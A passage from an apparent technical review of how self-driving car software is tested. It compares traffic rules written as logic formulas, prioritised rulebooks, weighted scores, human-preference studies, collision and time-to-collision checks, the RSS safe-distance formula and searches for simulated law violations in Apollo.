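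The other pair, an English sentence and its formula, requires drivers to give way to pedestrians and cyclists at junctions, except where there is a traffic sign numbered 205. In Germany that is the give-way sign, according to the paper on junctions by Maierhofer and colleagues. Both the sentence and the formula therefore release drivers from the duty to give way to a pedestrian when a sign tells them to give way. A language model that reproduced this formula would have been marked correct.

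Saha and colleagues found it slow and difficult to compare a long formula with a long legal text, so they checked each formula using an example drive instead. A program produced one of the shortest drives that the formula rejects, and at least two of the researchers decided whether that drive broke the law. They agreed that it did for 89 of the 106 formulas they reviewed, or 84%.

The check can reveal false alarms but not missed faults, because nobody looks at the drives that the formula accepts. NeuroSTAR's showcase example can miss a serious fault. Virginia requires drivers to pull over for an approaching emergency vehicle as quickly as traffic and road conditions permit, and to stay there until it has passed. NeuroSTAR translated "as quickly as ... permit" with the operator "eventually", so a car satisfies the formula even if it blocks an ambulance for ten minutes and pulls over only after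 the ambulance has found another way. A recording that ends two seconds after the siren starts would fail, even if the driver was already pulling over.

### Correct translations of vague rules

A careful reader can find mistranslations like the wrong "and" and the reversed "if" by comparing the formula with the rule, and better models will probably make fewer of them. But even a faithful translation can leave a tester unable to judge a drive.

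One of the 20 rules that Zin and colleagues used allows drivers to cross a solid white line "only in exceptional cases". Evaluators marked the translations from two of their three methods as correct, but the rule does not define an exceptional case, so even a perfect translation cannot determine whether a particular car was allowed to cross. Their model also wrote predicates such as "safe distance" without giving any distance. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* deliberately leaves the size of a safe gap open, because it depends on the road surface, the weather and the brakes. Anyone who wants to run that formula can see that they still have to choose the size of the gap.

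Ambiguous wording causes similar trouble. One instruction in the robot datasets is to go first to one place, then to another and stay there. The dataset's formula lets the robot visit the second place before the first, but Saha and colleagues think the word "first" rules this out. They removed 60 such pairs of instructions and formulas from two of the datasets, almost a third of the total. Otherwise, a model would have lost marks if its formula matched the other reading, which many people would accept.

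Engineers who fill in the missing meaning can arrive at quite different rules. German law requires drivers to go no faster than a speed at which they are in constant control of the vehicle. In *TR2MTL*, Manas and colleagues replaced this with a speed below the maximum limit before giving the rule to the language model, so a car driving just under the limit on black ice would count as under control. Esterle and colleagues took control to mean that the tyres do not lose their grip. Maierhofer and colleagues cite the same part of the law for their speed rule, which also limits the car's speed according to how far it can see. The *TR2MTL* version is hard to defend, but it is less clear whether grip is enough or the driver's view must count too, and reading the legal sentence more closely will not settle that.

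Any numerical threshold also creates a sharp boundary that the law does not have. Under the formula of Esterle and colleagues, a car fails if it overtakes 9 km/h faster than the other vehicle but passes at 11 km/h faster. A tester could use the robustness value to find such borderline drives and have people review them, as with Westhofen and colleagues' doubtful cases. This works only if the formula measures the right thing. The car that braked for the deer at 6 m/s², where the limit was 2, gets a value of −4. That looks like a serious violation, so the tester would have no reason to treat it as borderline.

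## What should the specification say when rules conflict?

A tester with a correct formula for every traffic rule would still need to know what a car should do when it cannot satisfy all of them. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses because their software prioritized getting out of a bus's way over staying stopped for it. Statutes settle some conflicts, for example by giving a police officer's instruction priority over a traffic sign, but they don't specify how far a car may cross a lane line to leave room for a parked van.

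A rulebook is a way to write such priorities down. It is a set of rules with an order of priority, and each rule scores how badly a drive violates it. The order may be partial, meaning that some pairs of rules are unranked. Andrea Censi and colleagues at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, introduced the idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* and used it in their own cars.

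### Rules as scores

Each rule takes the full record of a drive, including the movements of other road users, and returns a number. Zero means the car complied fully, and larger numbers mean worse violations. An engineer can derive the number from a formula's robustness value or use any other measure.

Censi and colleagues use a speed limit of 45 km/h to show why the choice of score matters. If the rule returns 0 for a car that stays below the limit and 1 for any other car, a car that has to speed briefly can't improve its score by slowing down again. They suggest counting the seconds spent above the limit, or multiplying that time by the highest excess speed. These two scores can rank the same drives differently. A car that speeds for 4 seconds and peaks at 55 km/h gets 4 on the first score and 40 on the second. A car that speeds for 10 seconds but peaks at 47 km/h gets 10 and 20.

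A rulebook can score collisions with people by the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that a slow impact scores better than a fast one. Because a rulebook does not forbid any drive outright, it can still identify the least bad option when every option is bad.

A tester counts drive *x* as at least as good as drive *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y* does, there is a higher-priority rule that *x* violates less. When all the rules are ranked in a single order, the highest rule on which the drives differ determines which is better, just as the first differing letter determines the alphabetical order of two words.

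### Four paths past an obstacle

Censi and colleagues illustrate a partial order with a car that meets an obstacle in its lane and has four possible paths. Path *a* ends at the obstacle, *b* squeezes past it inside the lane, and *c* and *d* cross the lane boundary to leave more room.

| Path | Blocked by the obstacle | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
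| *a* | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| *b* | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| *c* | No | Yes | No | Third shortest |
| *d* | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Their rulebook ranks blockage highest and path length lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in the middle and are not ranked against each other.

Path *a* comes last, because every other path gets past the obstacle and no rule outranks blockage. Path *c* beats *d*, because they tie on the first three rules and *c* is shorter. Paths *b* and *c* are unranked, because *b* is better on lane keeping, *c* is better on clearance, and neither rule has priority over the other. The same applies to *b* and *d*. So the rulebook ranks four of the six pairs, and a car that took either *b* or *c* would be following it.

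One more priority completes the ranking. If lane keeping outranks clearance, the order from best to worst is *b*, *c*, *d*, *a*. If clearance ranks higher, it is *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*. Censi and colleagues tried both versions in the planner for their Renault Zoe test car, with a stationary vehicle as the obstacle. The planned path stayed in the lane when lane keeping ranked higher and crossed the boundary when clearance did.

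A single priority can also determine which vehicle a car hits. In another of their experiments, the planner received false data showing two vehicles about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards its car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres a second and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane and hit the vehicle there, because the longer path left more distance for braking. When it prioritised avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was coming the wrong way. The car was not to blame for this collision, but the impact was faster than if it had swerved.

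Engineers can extend a rulebook without disturbing the rankings it already gives by adding a priority between two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule at the bottom. A country could therefore publish a short rulebook for carmakers to complete. A new rule anywhere above the bottom may overturn existing rankings. Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production code in 2019. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, down to not scaring farm animals, would take about 200.

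### Weighted sums and strict rankings

The more common way to handle conflicts is a weighted sum. The engineer multiplies each violation score by a weight, adds the results, and prefers the drive with the lowest total.

Suppose a car has to pass a parked van, and staying in its lane would leave it 30 centimetres short of the required clearance. An engineer might assign 1 penalty point for every 10 centimetres of missing clearance and 5 for crossing the lane line. Staying in the lane adds 3 points and crossing adds 5, so the car should stay. If staying would leave it 80 centimetres short, the penalty would be 8 points and the car should cross. A strict ranking of the two rules cannot produce both results. If clearance ranks first, the car crosses the line even when it is one centimetre short, and if lane keeping ranks first, it never crosses.

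Good weights for a weighted sum are hard to find. Halder and colleagues describe them as highly dependent on the scenario and easy to misinterpret. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) gives the example of a simple simulated task in which a robot should avoid walls and, less importantly, keep off a lawn. Only five of 20 weight settings avoided all wall collisions. With a weight of 30 for walls and 3 for the lawn, the robot did about as well as with a strict ranking. When the lawn's weight was raised to 10, the robot ended up more than a centimetre inside a wall in 189 of 200 runs.

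Strict rankings have the opposite fault, because a tiny difference on a higher rule can decide the result. In an example from Halder and colleagues, where lower scores are better, one drive scores 3.005 on the top rule and 100 on the next, and another scores 3.006 and 2. The first drive wins, although most people would call the top scores equal and choose the second. Halder and colleagues propose sorting violations into steps of severity, so that exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 km/h counts the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, but exceeding it by 10 km/h counts as much worse. This removes most of the oversensitivity, but some remains at the edges of the steps, as with any numerical threshold.

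Engineers can sometimes choose weights that reproduce a strict ranking exactly. *Weight Certificates for Convex Multi-Objective MPC* (2026) studies which weights do this for convex problems, a mathematically well-behaved class. Halder and colleagues note that such weights do not exist in general.

Evidence about which method better matches human judgement is limited. Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, asked 21 people to choose between two paths in each of seven traffic scenes viewed from above. A strict ranking that put safety first, then the distance left to the target, then path length, matched 84.9% of the 146 votes, while a sum with equal weights matched 65.1%. But nobody had tuned the weights, and the sum lost many of its points through ties in four of the scenes. Safety also never conflicted with reaching the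 target in these scenes, so a ranking that put the target first matched 84.9% too.

### What experienced drivers preferred

*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) is a larger study that gives a fairer comparison. The researchers created 92 simulated traffic scenarios with 576 different drives through them. The 65 paid annotators, each with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, watched videos of two drives through the same scenario and judged which was more reasonable. They gave 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair. The researchers combined these into a score for every drive and took the higher-scoring drive in each pair as the crowd's preference.

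Experts had written a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing the data. They ranked collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable people first, followed by collisions with vehicles, and put clearance from other vehicles, the speed limit and lane keeping near the bottom. The rulebook left 118 pairs unranked, so the researchers decided those with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions learned from the data. They compared this combination with several models trained on the same 14 violation scores.

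| Method | Agreement with the crowd's preference |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 82.3% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% |
| Rulebook, with a decision tree for unranked pairs | 78.4% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% |

Logistic regression, a weighted sum whose weights come from the data, did no better than the strict ranking after allowing for the uncertainty of two to four percentage points in each figure. The median annotator agreed with the crowd's preference 84.1% of the time.

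The two methods made different kinds of mistakes, which average agreement does not show. In one pair, the car hit a pedestrian in one drive and a vehicle in the other. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred the drive where it hit the vehicle. The rulebook also ranked that drive higher, because its top rule protects people. The logistic regression and the random forest both ranked the drive where the car hit the pedestrian higher, even though about 14% of all the pairs involved a collision.

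The strict ranking failed on a pair of drives in which one went slightly onto the wrong side of the road and the other passed far too close to a vehicle on its right. The rulebook ranked the close pass higher because keeping to the correct side had priority. All 14 annotators preferred the other drive. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of a higher rule if it is below a threshold learned from data.

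Other mistakes came from the rules themselves. The rulebook penalised a car for passing pedestrians on the pavement at a distance that the annotators thought was fine, so it ranked a drive that changed lanes to avoid them as better. It also ranked a drive that passed a pedestrian on the road slowly but closely as worse than one that passed much faster with more room, and 33 of 34 annotators disagreed. No rule required the car to give way at a pedestrian crossing.

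The experiments took place in sunny weather on two simple maps, with no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, so the results may not carry over to busier roads. The simulated road users also did not react to the car.

### Nineteen rules in seven groups

In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) built a larger rulebook as part of a benchmark for driving software. Its 19 rules can be ordered in more than 10<sup>35</sup> ways if some pairs may remain unranked. Nobody could examine that many orders, so they sorted the rules into seven groups, such as safety-critical rules, rules about the road's layout, and passenger comfort. The groups can be ranked from first to last in only 5,040 ways, and every rule in a higher group outranks every rule in a lower one.

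They tested the rulebook on Helou and colleagues' data, leaving out the progress and comfort groups because the dataset did not support them. Without training, it matched the crowd's preference 80.9% of the time. This is close to the random forest's 82.3%, and the uncertainties overlap. Tuning numbers inside the rules, such as the required clearances, raised the rulebook's score to 81.8%.

Chang and colleagues also reworded three of the rules without changing the priorities. The clearance rules normally score a drive by its worst moment. Adding up all the shortfalls instead changed the preferred drive in only 6 pairs. The rule about the correct side of the road normally requires the whole car to be on that side. Requiring only the centre of the car to be there changed the preference in 69 pairs and lowered agreement from 81.0% to 79.0%. Under this wording, a car 1.8 metres wide can extend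 nearly 0.9 metres over the line without violating the rule.

The third change affected how the rules label nearby vehicles as ahead, left or right. The default wording uses the car's future path, and the alternative uses the direction the car is pointing. The preference changed in 23 pairs, but the rule that decided the preference changed 251 times. This would hardly affect a count of correct answers, but it matters more to an engineer who has to explain to an authority why one drive was better than another, because the explanation would often cite a different rule.

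### How much of the gap is human disagreement?

Chang and colleagues attribute a significant part of the remaining 19 percentage points to variation in human judgement. They cite the median annotator's agreement of about 84% as evidence, and conclude that a rulebook is unlikely to agree perfectly with the crowd.

However, a rulebook can exceed the 84% figure. If seven out of ten people prefer one drive, the average person agrees with the majority 70% of the time, but a rulebook that prefers the same drive agrees with the majority every time. In the survey by Pohl and colleagues, their strict ranking matched 84.9% of the individual votes, yet it chose the majority's path in all seven scenes, so no other ranking could have matched more votes.

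Helou and colleagues reported accuracy separately for pairs with stronger and weaker annotator agreement, which allows a more direct test.

| Annotators who chose the more popular drive | Number of pairs | Rulebook with decision tree | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 180 | 57.4% | 60.9% |
| 60–70% | 146 | 66.2% | 65.2% |
| 70–80% | 325 | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 80–90% | 268 | 75.4% | 82.7% |
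| 90–100% | 763 | 86.8% | 93.3% |

Disagreement among the annotators probably didn't cause most of the rulebook's errors. On pairs where more than 80% of the annotators chose the same drive, the rulebook was still wrong about 13% of the time, twice as often as the random forest, which used the same 14 scores. Multiplying the error rates by the numbers of pairs shows that about 44% of the rulebook's errors were on these pairs. About three quarters of the annotators also matched the crowd's preference better than the rulebook did on the pairs they had judged. Their own votes counted towards that preference, but this gave them only a small advantage because each pair had about 24 votes.

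Disagreement among annotators explains some of the gap. On the 180 most evenly split pairs, a different group of annotators could easily have preferred the other drive. If the crowd's preference on those pairs were random, even a perfect method would get about 90 of them wrong, or 5% of all pairs. The next most evenly split group would add a little more. Chang and colleagues' rulebook differs from the one in the table, so its errors may fall on different pairs, but disagreement probably explains at most a third of its 19-point gap.

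Some apparent disagreement may also come from unclear pictures or videos rather than different views on how a car should drive. In Pohl and colleagues' survey, 7 of 20 people chose a path that hit a cyclist, probably because the cyclist was hard to see in the simplified picture. Helou and colleagues report that their videos did not always make clear whether a collision had happened.

### A separate order for each scenario

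Chang and colleagues then let the priorities vary between scenarios. They kept the safety-critical group at the top and searched for the order of the other groups that best matched the annotators in each scenario. Agreement rose to 85.1% when the search could swap only neighbouring groups and to 86.0% when it could swap any two.

These figures probably overstate the benefit. The four remaining groups can be ordered in 24 ways, and each scenario has an average of about 18 pairs. With so few pairs, the best of 24 orders will often beat the default partly by luck. Chang and colleagues appear to have measured agreement on the same pairs they used to choose the orders, and that doesn't show how well a tuned order would predict preferences about new drives.

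In one scenario, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. The default rulebook prefers a drive that changes lanes or swerves to keep its distance from them, but most annotators preferred the car to hold its course. The tuning search therefore moved the rules on predictable driving above the rules on clearance for this scenario.

Chang and colleagues suggest that the annotators cared about who caused the lack of clearance. If so, the problem is in the clearance rule, which penalises the car no matter who closes the gap. The tuned order fixes the result for this scene, but it also makes clearance less important when the car itself drives too close. An engineer could instead write a rule that penalises the car only for clearance it takes away, and use it in every scenario. That would keep the specification general, although responsibility is hard to define when a car and a pedestrian are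 moving towards each other.

A specification can change the order of its rules to suit the circumstances and still be general. Chang and colleagues propose that an ambulance on duty should put progress above some road rules, and that a car with weak brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance. An engineer can state these conditions in advance and apply them on any road. An order fitted to one simulated scene has no such condition, so someone has to decide which new situations are similar enough to use it in. A situation that resembles none of the listed scenes gets only the default order. A specification made of many fitted orders therefore brings back the problem of listing every situation.

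### Testing with a rulebook

A rulebook shows which of two drives is better, but a tester usually has one drive and needs to know whether it is acceptable. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) turns the ranking into an oracle. A program searches for a better drive from the same starting point, and the recorded drive fails if it breaks a rule and the program finds a better one. Otherwise it passes.

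This allows for situations in which every option breaks a rule. But it fails a car that crossed the lane line by 40 centimetres if 39 would have been enough. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this may fail too many drives, and suggest a "provisional pass" for cases that need a closer look. If the search uses the recorded movements of other road users, it also relies on information that the car lacked when it had to act.

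Chang and colleagues measure how serious the violations are instead of searching for alternatives. They give each rule a weight of 2<sup>*m*</sup>, where *m* is the number of rules below it, and add up the weights of the rules the car breaks on a drive. In a rulebook with four rules in a single order, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1. Breaking only the top rule scores 8, while breaking the other three scores 7. The total therefore reflects the rules' priorities, but not how badly the car broke each rule.

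They also needed a manageable set of test scenes. Even with only two other cars and one pedestrian, their scene generator, which writes scenes in a language called Scenic, allows 3,232 combinations of manoeuvres and positions. They described each combination by seven attributes, such as what the ego vehicle is doing and where each of the others is. A program then chose 100 combinations, each time picking the one that differed most from those already chosen. Every combination left out differs from one of the chosen ones in at most two attributes. The chosen scenes therefore cover these attributes well, but the generator has no cyclists. Another 100 scenes had no pedestrian, and 27 came from Californian reports of collisions involving automated vehicles.

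Chang and colleagues ran two simple driving programs through these scenes in simulation, 30 times each with different speeds and distances. Depending on the program and the type of scene, between 77% and 99% of the runs broke at least one rule. An oracle that failed a car for breaking any rule would reject most runs, so a tester has to decide how serious a violation must be before the car fails. In one scene, where an oncoming car turned left across the ego vehicle's path, the ego vehicle hit it in one run and swerved off the road to avoid it in another. Both runs broke several rules, but the collision is worse under the rule priorities.

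### Who should set the priorities?

Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, rather than engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate. They would leave the remaining choices to each manufacturer. Their experiment with the unavoidable collision supports this view, because a company that may have to pay for crashes has a reason to rank avoiding blame above reducing impact speed.

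Researchers can survey the public, but the result depends on whom they ask. Helou and colleagues accepted only experienced drivers, who may judge a close pass differently from pedestrians. Companies can also set priorities through the instructions they give to paid raters. For *WOD-E2E* (2025), a Waymo dataset of rare and difficult driving scenes, trained raters start each path at 10 points and deduct points for its faults. The resulting score is close to a weighted sum, with the weights set by whoever decides the deductions.

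Specialists agree that safety should come first, but they agree much less about how to rank other considerations. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* reports interviews with 18 of them, mostly academics. They considered an automated car behind a slow cyclist on a road with solid double yellow lines, with the opposite lane empty and a passenger who had to get to a meeting. The weight they gave the law depended on the circumstances. One of them wanted cars to break the speed limit when keeping to it would increase the risk, but to obey roundabout rules even where local drivers ignore them. A single ranking of law against local custom could not express both views.

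A regulator could use a partial order to set only the priorities people agree on. In the obstacle example, it could require cars to get past the obstacle but leave open whether staying in the lane matters more than keeping clearance. A tester could then fail a car that stopped at the obstacle for no good reason, but would have to accept both a car that stayed in its lane and passed close to the obstacle and one that crossed the line to leave more room.

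## Which faults can be caught with a few general safety properties?

Most people would rank avoiding a crash above almost everything else a car does, so a tester can check for crashes without settling the rest of the ranking. A property-based oracle checks every drive against a few general conditions, such as not crashing, whatever the manoeuvre, and fails any drive that breaks one.

The usual conditions are that the car hits nothing, keeps some margin from other road users and reaches its destination. Some testers use many more. Tang and colleagues mention research that combined 26 measures of driving quality.

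### Collisions

A simulator has the outline of every object, so a program can detect a collision by checking whether two outlines touch. It is harder to tell whether the car was to blame. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car on a busy motorway with vehicles on all sides. The car cannot guarantee that none of them will hit it, and a car that avoided all such positions could not drive at all.

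Simulated traffic that cannot react makes this problem worse. In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rebuilt recorded drives as virtual scenes and tested four learned driving systems in them. In one version, the other vehicles repeated their recorded movements. If the tested car slowed down where the recorded car had not, the vehicle behind drove into it. Out of 656 runs, 195 had a collision that was not the tested car's fault and 113 had one that was, so a plain collision check would have raised more false alarms than correct ones. When the other vehicles could brake for the tested car, the number of runs with a collision that was not its fault fell to 9. The number with a collision that was its fault rose to 139, a change small enough to be chance.

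Testers often assign blame with simple rules. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) uses these:

| At the moment of contact | Is the ego vehicle at fault? |
|---|---|
| The ego vehicle is stationary | No |
| The other road user is stationary | Yes |
| The other road user comes from behind | Only if the ego vehicle was changing lanes |
| The ego vehicle is closing in on someone ahead | Yes |

These rules work for most everyday collisions, but under them a car that stopped in the fast lane of a motorway for no reason would not be at fault if it was still stationary when a lorry hit it. A car would also be at fault for hitting a slower vehicle that had just cut in 2 metres ahead. *Dynasto* (2026) addresses the cut-in problem in tests where one car tries to make another crash. It counts a collision as a fault only if the first car started its manoeuvre far enough away for the other to react.

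A collision check also passes careless driving that happens not to cause a collision. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a car that joins a main road at a constant speed, ignoring a vehicle already on it. In one version of the example, the two never collide if their positions differ by more than 10 metres. A tester who tried only such positions would pass a car that never gives way.

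### Time to collision

Testers can catch some near misses by measuring time to collision, the time until two road users would touch if both kept their current speed and direction. When one car follows another, it is the gap divided by the difference in speed. A car travelling at 20 m/s that is 20 metres behind a car travelling at 15 m/s has a time to collision of 4 seconds. The tester picks a threshold, say two seconds, and fails any drive in which the time to collision falls below it.

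This measure misses tailgating. If two cars drive 2 metres apart at the same speed, the gap never closes, so their time to collision is infinite. The measure also raises false alarms, because it ignores braking that is already under way. Suppose a car brakes gently, at 3 m/s², and stops 2 metres behind a queue. When it has slowed to 10 m/s, it is 18.7 metres from the queue and its time to collision is 1.9 seconds. The time to collision then falls to a minimum of about 1.2 seconds, so a two-second threshold would fail an ordinary stop.

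### Reaching the destination

A car that never moves would pass a test that only checks for driving into things, so testers usually also require the car to complete its trip. This requirement can expose faults that put nobody in danger. *SafePlanner* (2026) describes one in Apollo, an open-source self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo stops the car at a stop sign by placing an imaginary wall in front of it. Only the stop-sign code can make the car ignore the wall and drive on. If the route changes at the wrong moment, the software switches to ordinary lane following, and the car stays behind the wall permanently.

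In *Drivora*, Cheng, Briand and Zhou (2026) found a system that stood still for a long time because it mistook a speed-limit sign for a stop sign. They also found three self-driving cars, all running the same software, that blocked one another and could not get out.

An unfinished trip does not always mean the car made a mistake. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems with Hypothesis Validation* (2026) describes another Apollo bug, in which the car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle because its software wrongly predicted that the vehicle would get in the way. There was enough room to overtake, so waiting was a fault. With too little room, waiting would have been correct, and the record would have shown the same unfinished trip.

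### A safe distance from the worst case

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), Mobileye's set of formal rules, sets a minimum following distance, so testers can catch tailgating before anyone has to brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted a proof of safety because test mileage could not provide one. They estimated that a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that its cars cause no more than one death per billion hours, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software.

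The distance comes from a worst-case story about two cars in one lane. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect. The driver behind takes a moment to react, and in that moment is still accelerating. Then the rear car brakes, but only moderately. The gap is safe if the rear car still stops in time:

d = max(0, v<sub>r</sub>·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v<sub>r</sub> + ρ·a)² / (2·b<sub>min</sub>) − v<sub>f</sub>² / (2·b<sub>max</sub>))

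- d is the smallest safe gap.
- v<sub>r</sub> and v<sub>f</sub> are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ is the rear car's reaction time.
- a is the most the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b<sub>min</sub> is the least braking the rear car will then apply.
- b<sub>max</sub> is the hardest braking to expect from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers while reacting. By the end of that time, its speed has risen to v<sub>r</sub> + ρ·a, and the next term is its braking distance from that speed. The last term is the front car's braking distance. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

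Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s² and b<sub>max</sub> = 8 m/s².

| | b<sub>min</sub> = 4 m/s² | b<sub>min</sub> = 6 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| Distance covered while reacting | 10.4 m | 10.4 m |
| Rear car's braking distance | 57.8 m | 38.5 m |
| Front car's braking distance (subtracted) | 25.0 m | 25.0 m |
| Safe gap | 43.2 m | 23.9 m |

A gap shorter than d does not by itself break the rules, since the front car may have slowed down. The rear car must then begin braking within the reaction time, at b<sub>min</sub> or harder, and continue until the gap is safe again. An RSS-based oracle checks whether it did so. Braking this way prevents rear-end collisions because the formula covers the moment when the gap shrinks to d, and a rear car that responds as required from then on will stop in time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the distance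 rules for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other.

For oncoming cars, the safe distance is the sum of both stopping distances, and under RSS the car on the wrong side of the road must brake harder. This rule can settle one of the doubtful cases in the earlier cyclist example, in which a car doing 30 mph crosses the centre line to overtake a slow cyclist while another car approaches at 40 mph. With the same reaction time and acceleration as above, and braking of 6 m/s² for the overtaking car and 4 m/s² for the other, the safe distance is about 82 metres. If the cars start 130 metres apart, they reach that distance halfway through the three-second pass. The overtaking car would then have to brake, and the oracle would fail it if it carried on. It would still fail if both cars could brake at 8 m/s², because the safe distance would be about 54 metres and the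 cars would be only about 36 metres apart at the end of the pass.

### Who decides what braking is reasonable?

The formula is exact, but its result depends on values that someone has to choose. A car that follows at a steady 30 metres fails if b<sub>min</sub> is 4 m/s² and passes if it is 6. When 4.5-metre cars keep the required gap at 72 km/h, a lane carries about 1,500 vehicles an hour if b<sub>min</sub> is 4 and 2,500 if it is 6. If the rear car had to allow for unlimited braking by the car in front, it would have to treat every moving car as if it were standing still, which in this example means a gap of 68 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between caution and traffic flow. They argue that regulators should set the values, and that these can differ between robotic and human drivers and between dry and icy roads.

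In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard that lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to make in common situations, such as how hard the vehicle ahead might brake. It covers other safety models as well as RSS, but it does not set values for the assumptions. Two developers could both comply even if one's assumptions lead to a gap of 43 metres and the other's to 24, so a tester cannot fail a drive using the standard alone.

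The criticism that RSS avoids blame rather than accidents applies, for example, when another car cuts in too closely. The basic rules require that car to stop moving sideways but place no new duty on the car being cut off. Mobileye answers this with an additional rule that if the other driver does not respond properly, the car being cut off must avoid a collision if it can do so without causing another. This meets much of the objection, but the duty begins only once the two cars are dangerously close, whereas a careful driver would drop back earlier from someone weaving between lanes.

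The proof also depends on physical assumptions that do not always hold. One is that the rear car's guaranteed braking is weaker than the hardest braking expected from the car ahead. If a car that brakes at 8 m/s² follows a loaded lorry that can manage only 4, with the other values unchanged, the formula gives a safe gap of zero. The car would need about 2.4 metres, because it gains on the lorry before its own brakes take hold. A regulator could avoid this by assuming that every vehicle can brake hard, but cars would then have to leave longer gaps behind lorries.

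The proof covers the car's decisions but not its perception. Uber's car in Tempe kept mispredicting a woman's path, so it could not have kept a proper distance from her. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues handle sensing errors separately, with independent sensor systems that check each other. In simulation, a tester can avoid the problem by calculating distances from the true positions.

### Searching for broken laws

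A car could run every red light and still reach its destination without a collision, as Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) point out in *LawBreaker*. They wrote Chinese traffic laws as temporal-logic formulas and built a program to search for simulated drives that break those laws.

The program first works out the different ways to break each formula. For example, a car can break the yellow-light rule by rushing through when it had room to stop, or by hesitating at the line until the light turns red and then crossing. The program then runs a batch of random traffic scenes and uses the robustness value to find the drives that came closest to a violation. It changes those scenes slightly, such as by moving a vehicle or adding rain, and runs them again.

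Sun and colleagues tested two versions of Apollo against 24 traffic laws and found drives that broke 14 of them. An accident also occurred in 173 tests, 77 with the older version and 96 with the newer one, which used a learned network for its decisions. The guided search covered about 23 of 82 possible kinds of violation on average, and random scenes covered about 20. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from checking the laws rather than from guiding the search.

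It is unclear how many of these violations were real faults. Sun and colleagues reran each problem at least three times, which filters out one-off glitches, but they could not rule out that the simulator had caused some of the problems, and they give no count of confirmed faults. Apollo also may not have caused all 173 accidents. The program recorded any accident that happened during a drive that also broke a law. The scene script set the other vehicles' movements, so some of them may have driven into Apollo's car, much as the replayed traffic did in the tests by Li and colleagues.

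Some of the formulas are also stricter than the law. Chinese law allows drivers to turn right at a red light if they do not hinder anyone. The formula requires them to turn in that case, so a car that waits for green violates it. Waiting is legal, though Sun and colleagues do count inefficient driving as a problem.

A more recent search program has the same weakness. In *ROMAN*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 12,800 scenes generated by LawBreaker to produce new scenes likely to cause serious violations. A language model helped rate how serious each violation was. They tested a later version of Apollo against 81 formulas and found that it violated all of them. Their scenes produced 56% more violations on average than LawBreaker's at junctions of two-way roads, but only about 5% more at another type of junction.

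Only Chi and colleagues' program found "violations" of certain clauses, including one that lets vehicles proceed on yellow if they have already passed the stop line. Nobody can break a law that only gives permission, so the car was presumably slow to move in these drives. At T-junctions, the average scene contained almost ten violations. Apollo may drive very badly there, or many of the formulas may count acceptable driving as a violation. Chi and colleagues do not report how many of the violations were real faults.

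Other researchers check fewer laws. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) counts only red-light, stop-sign and speeding violations, which are harder to dispute.

The best evidence that legal checks can find real violations comes from a field test at a Chinese competition. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, monitored 20 self-driving systems from research institutions as the cars drove on real roads among virtual traffic, in 15 situations. The monitor checked the driving against requirements that a language model had derived from Chinese law. According to the monitor, 85% of the systems crossed lane markings illegally, and more than half failed to give way properly, for example to emergency vehicles or to pedestrians on crossings. Experts confirmed the monitor's results, which is good evidence against false alarms but does not show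 how many violations the monitor missed. The rates are also a poor guide to everyday driving, since the organisers chose situations in which violations were likely.

The same rules can be used to warn of violations before they happen. A rule against collisions is of little use for this, because by the time a car is certain to break it, it is too late to intervene. *PROBGUARD* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) used LawBreaker's rules and a statistical model of how drives usually develop to estimate the risk of a violation during a drive. At a setting that raised no false alarms in the tests, it warned of violations up to 16 seconds ahead.

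### What passing every check establishes

A property is a necessary condition for correct driving if every correct drive satisfies it. A car that breaks such a property has made a mistake, but a car can satisfy it and still drive incorrectly. Many of the properties that testers use are not strictly necessary, because a blameless car can be in a collision, and a car may have to cross a solid line to avoid one. When a check for one of these properties raises an alarm, someone still has to review the drive and decide whether the car was wrong.

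Several checks together catch more than any one of them, because they fail in different places.

| Fault | Check that would catch it |
|---|---|
| Uber's car hits a pedestrian in Tempe | No collision |
| A car follows 2 metres behind another at the same speed | Safe following distance |
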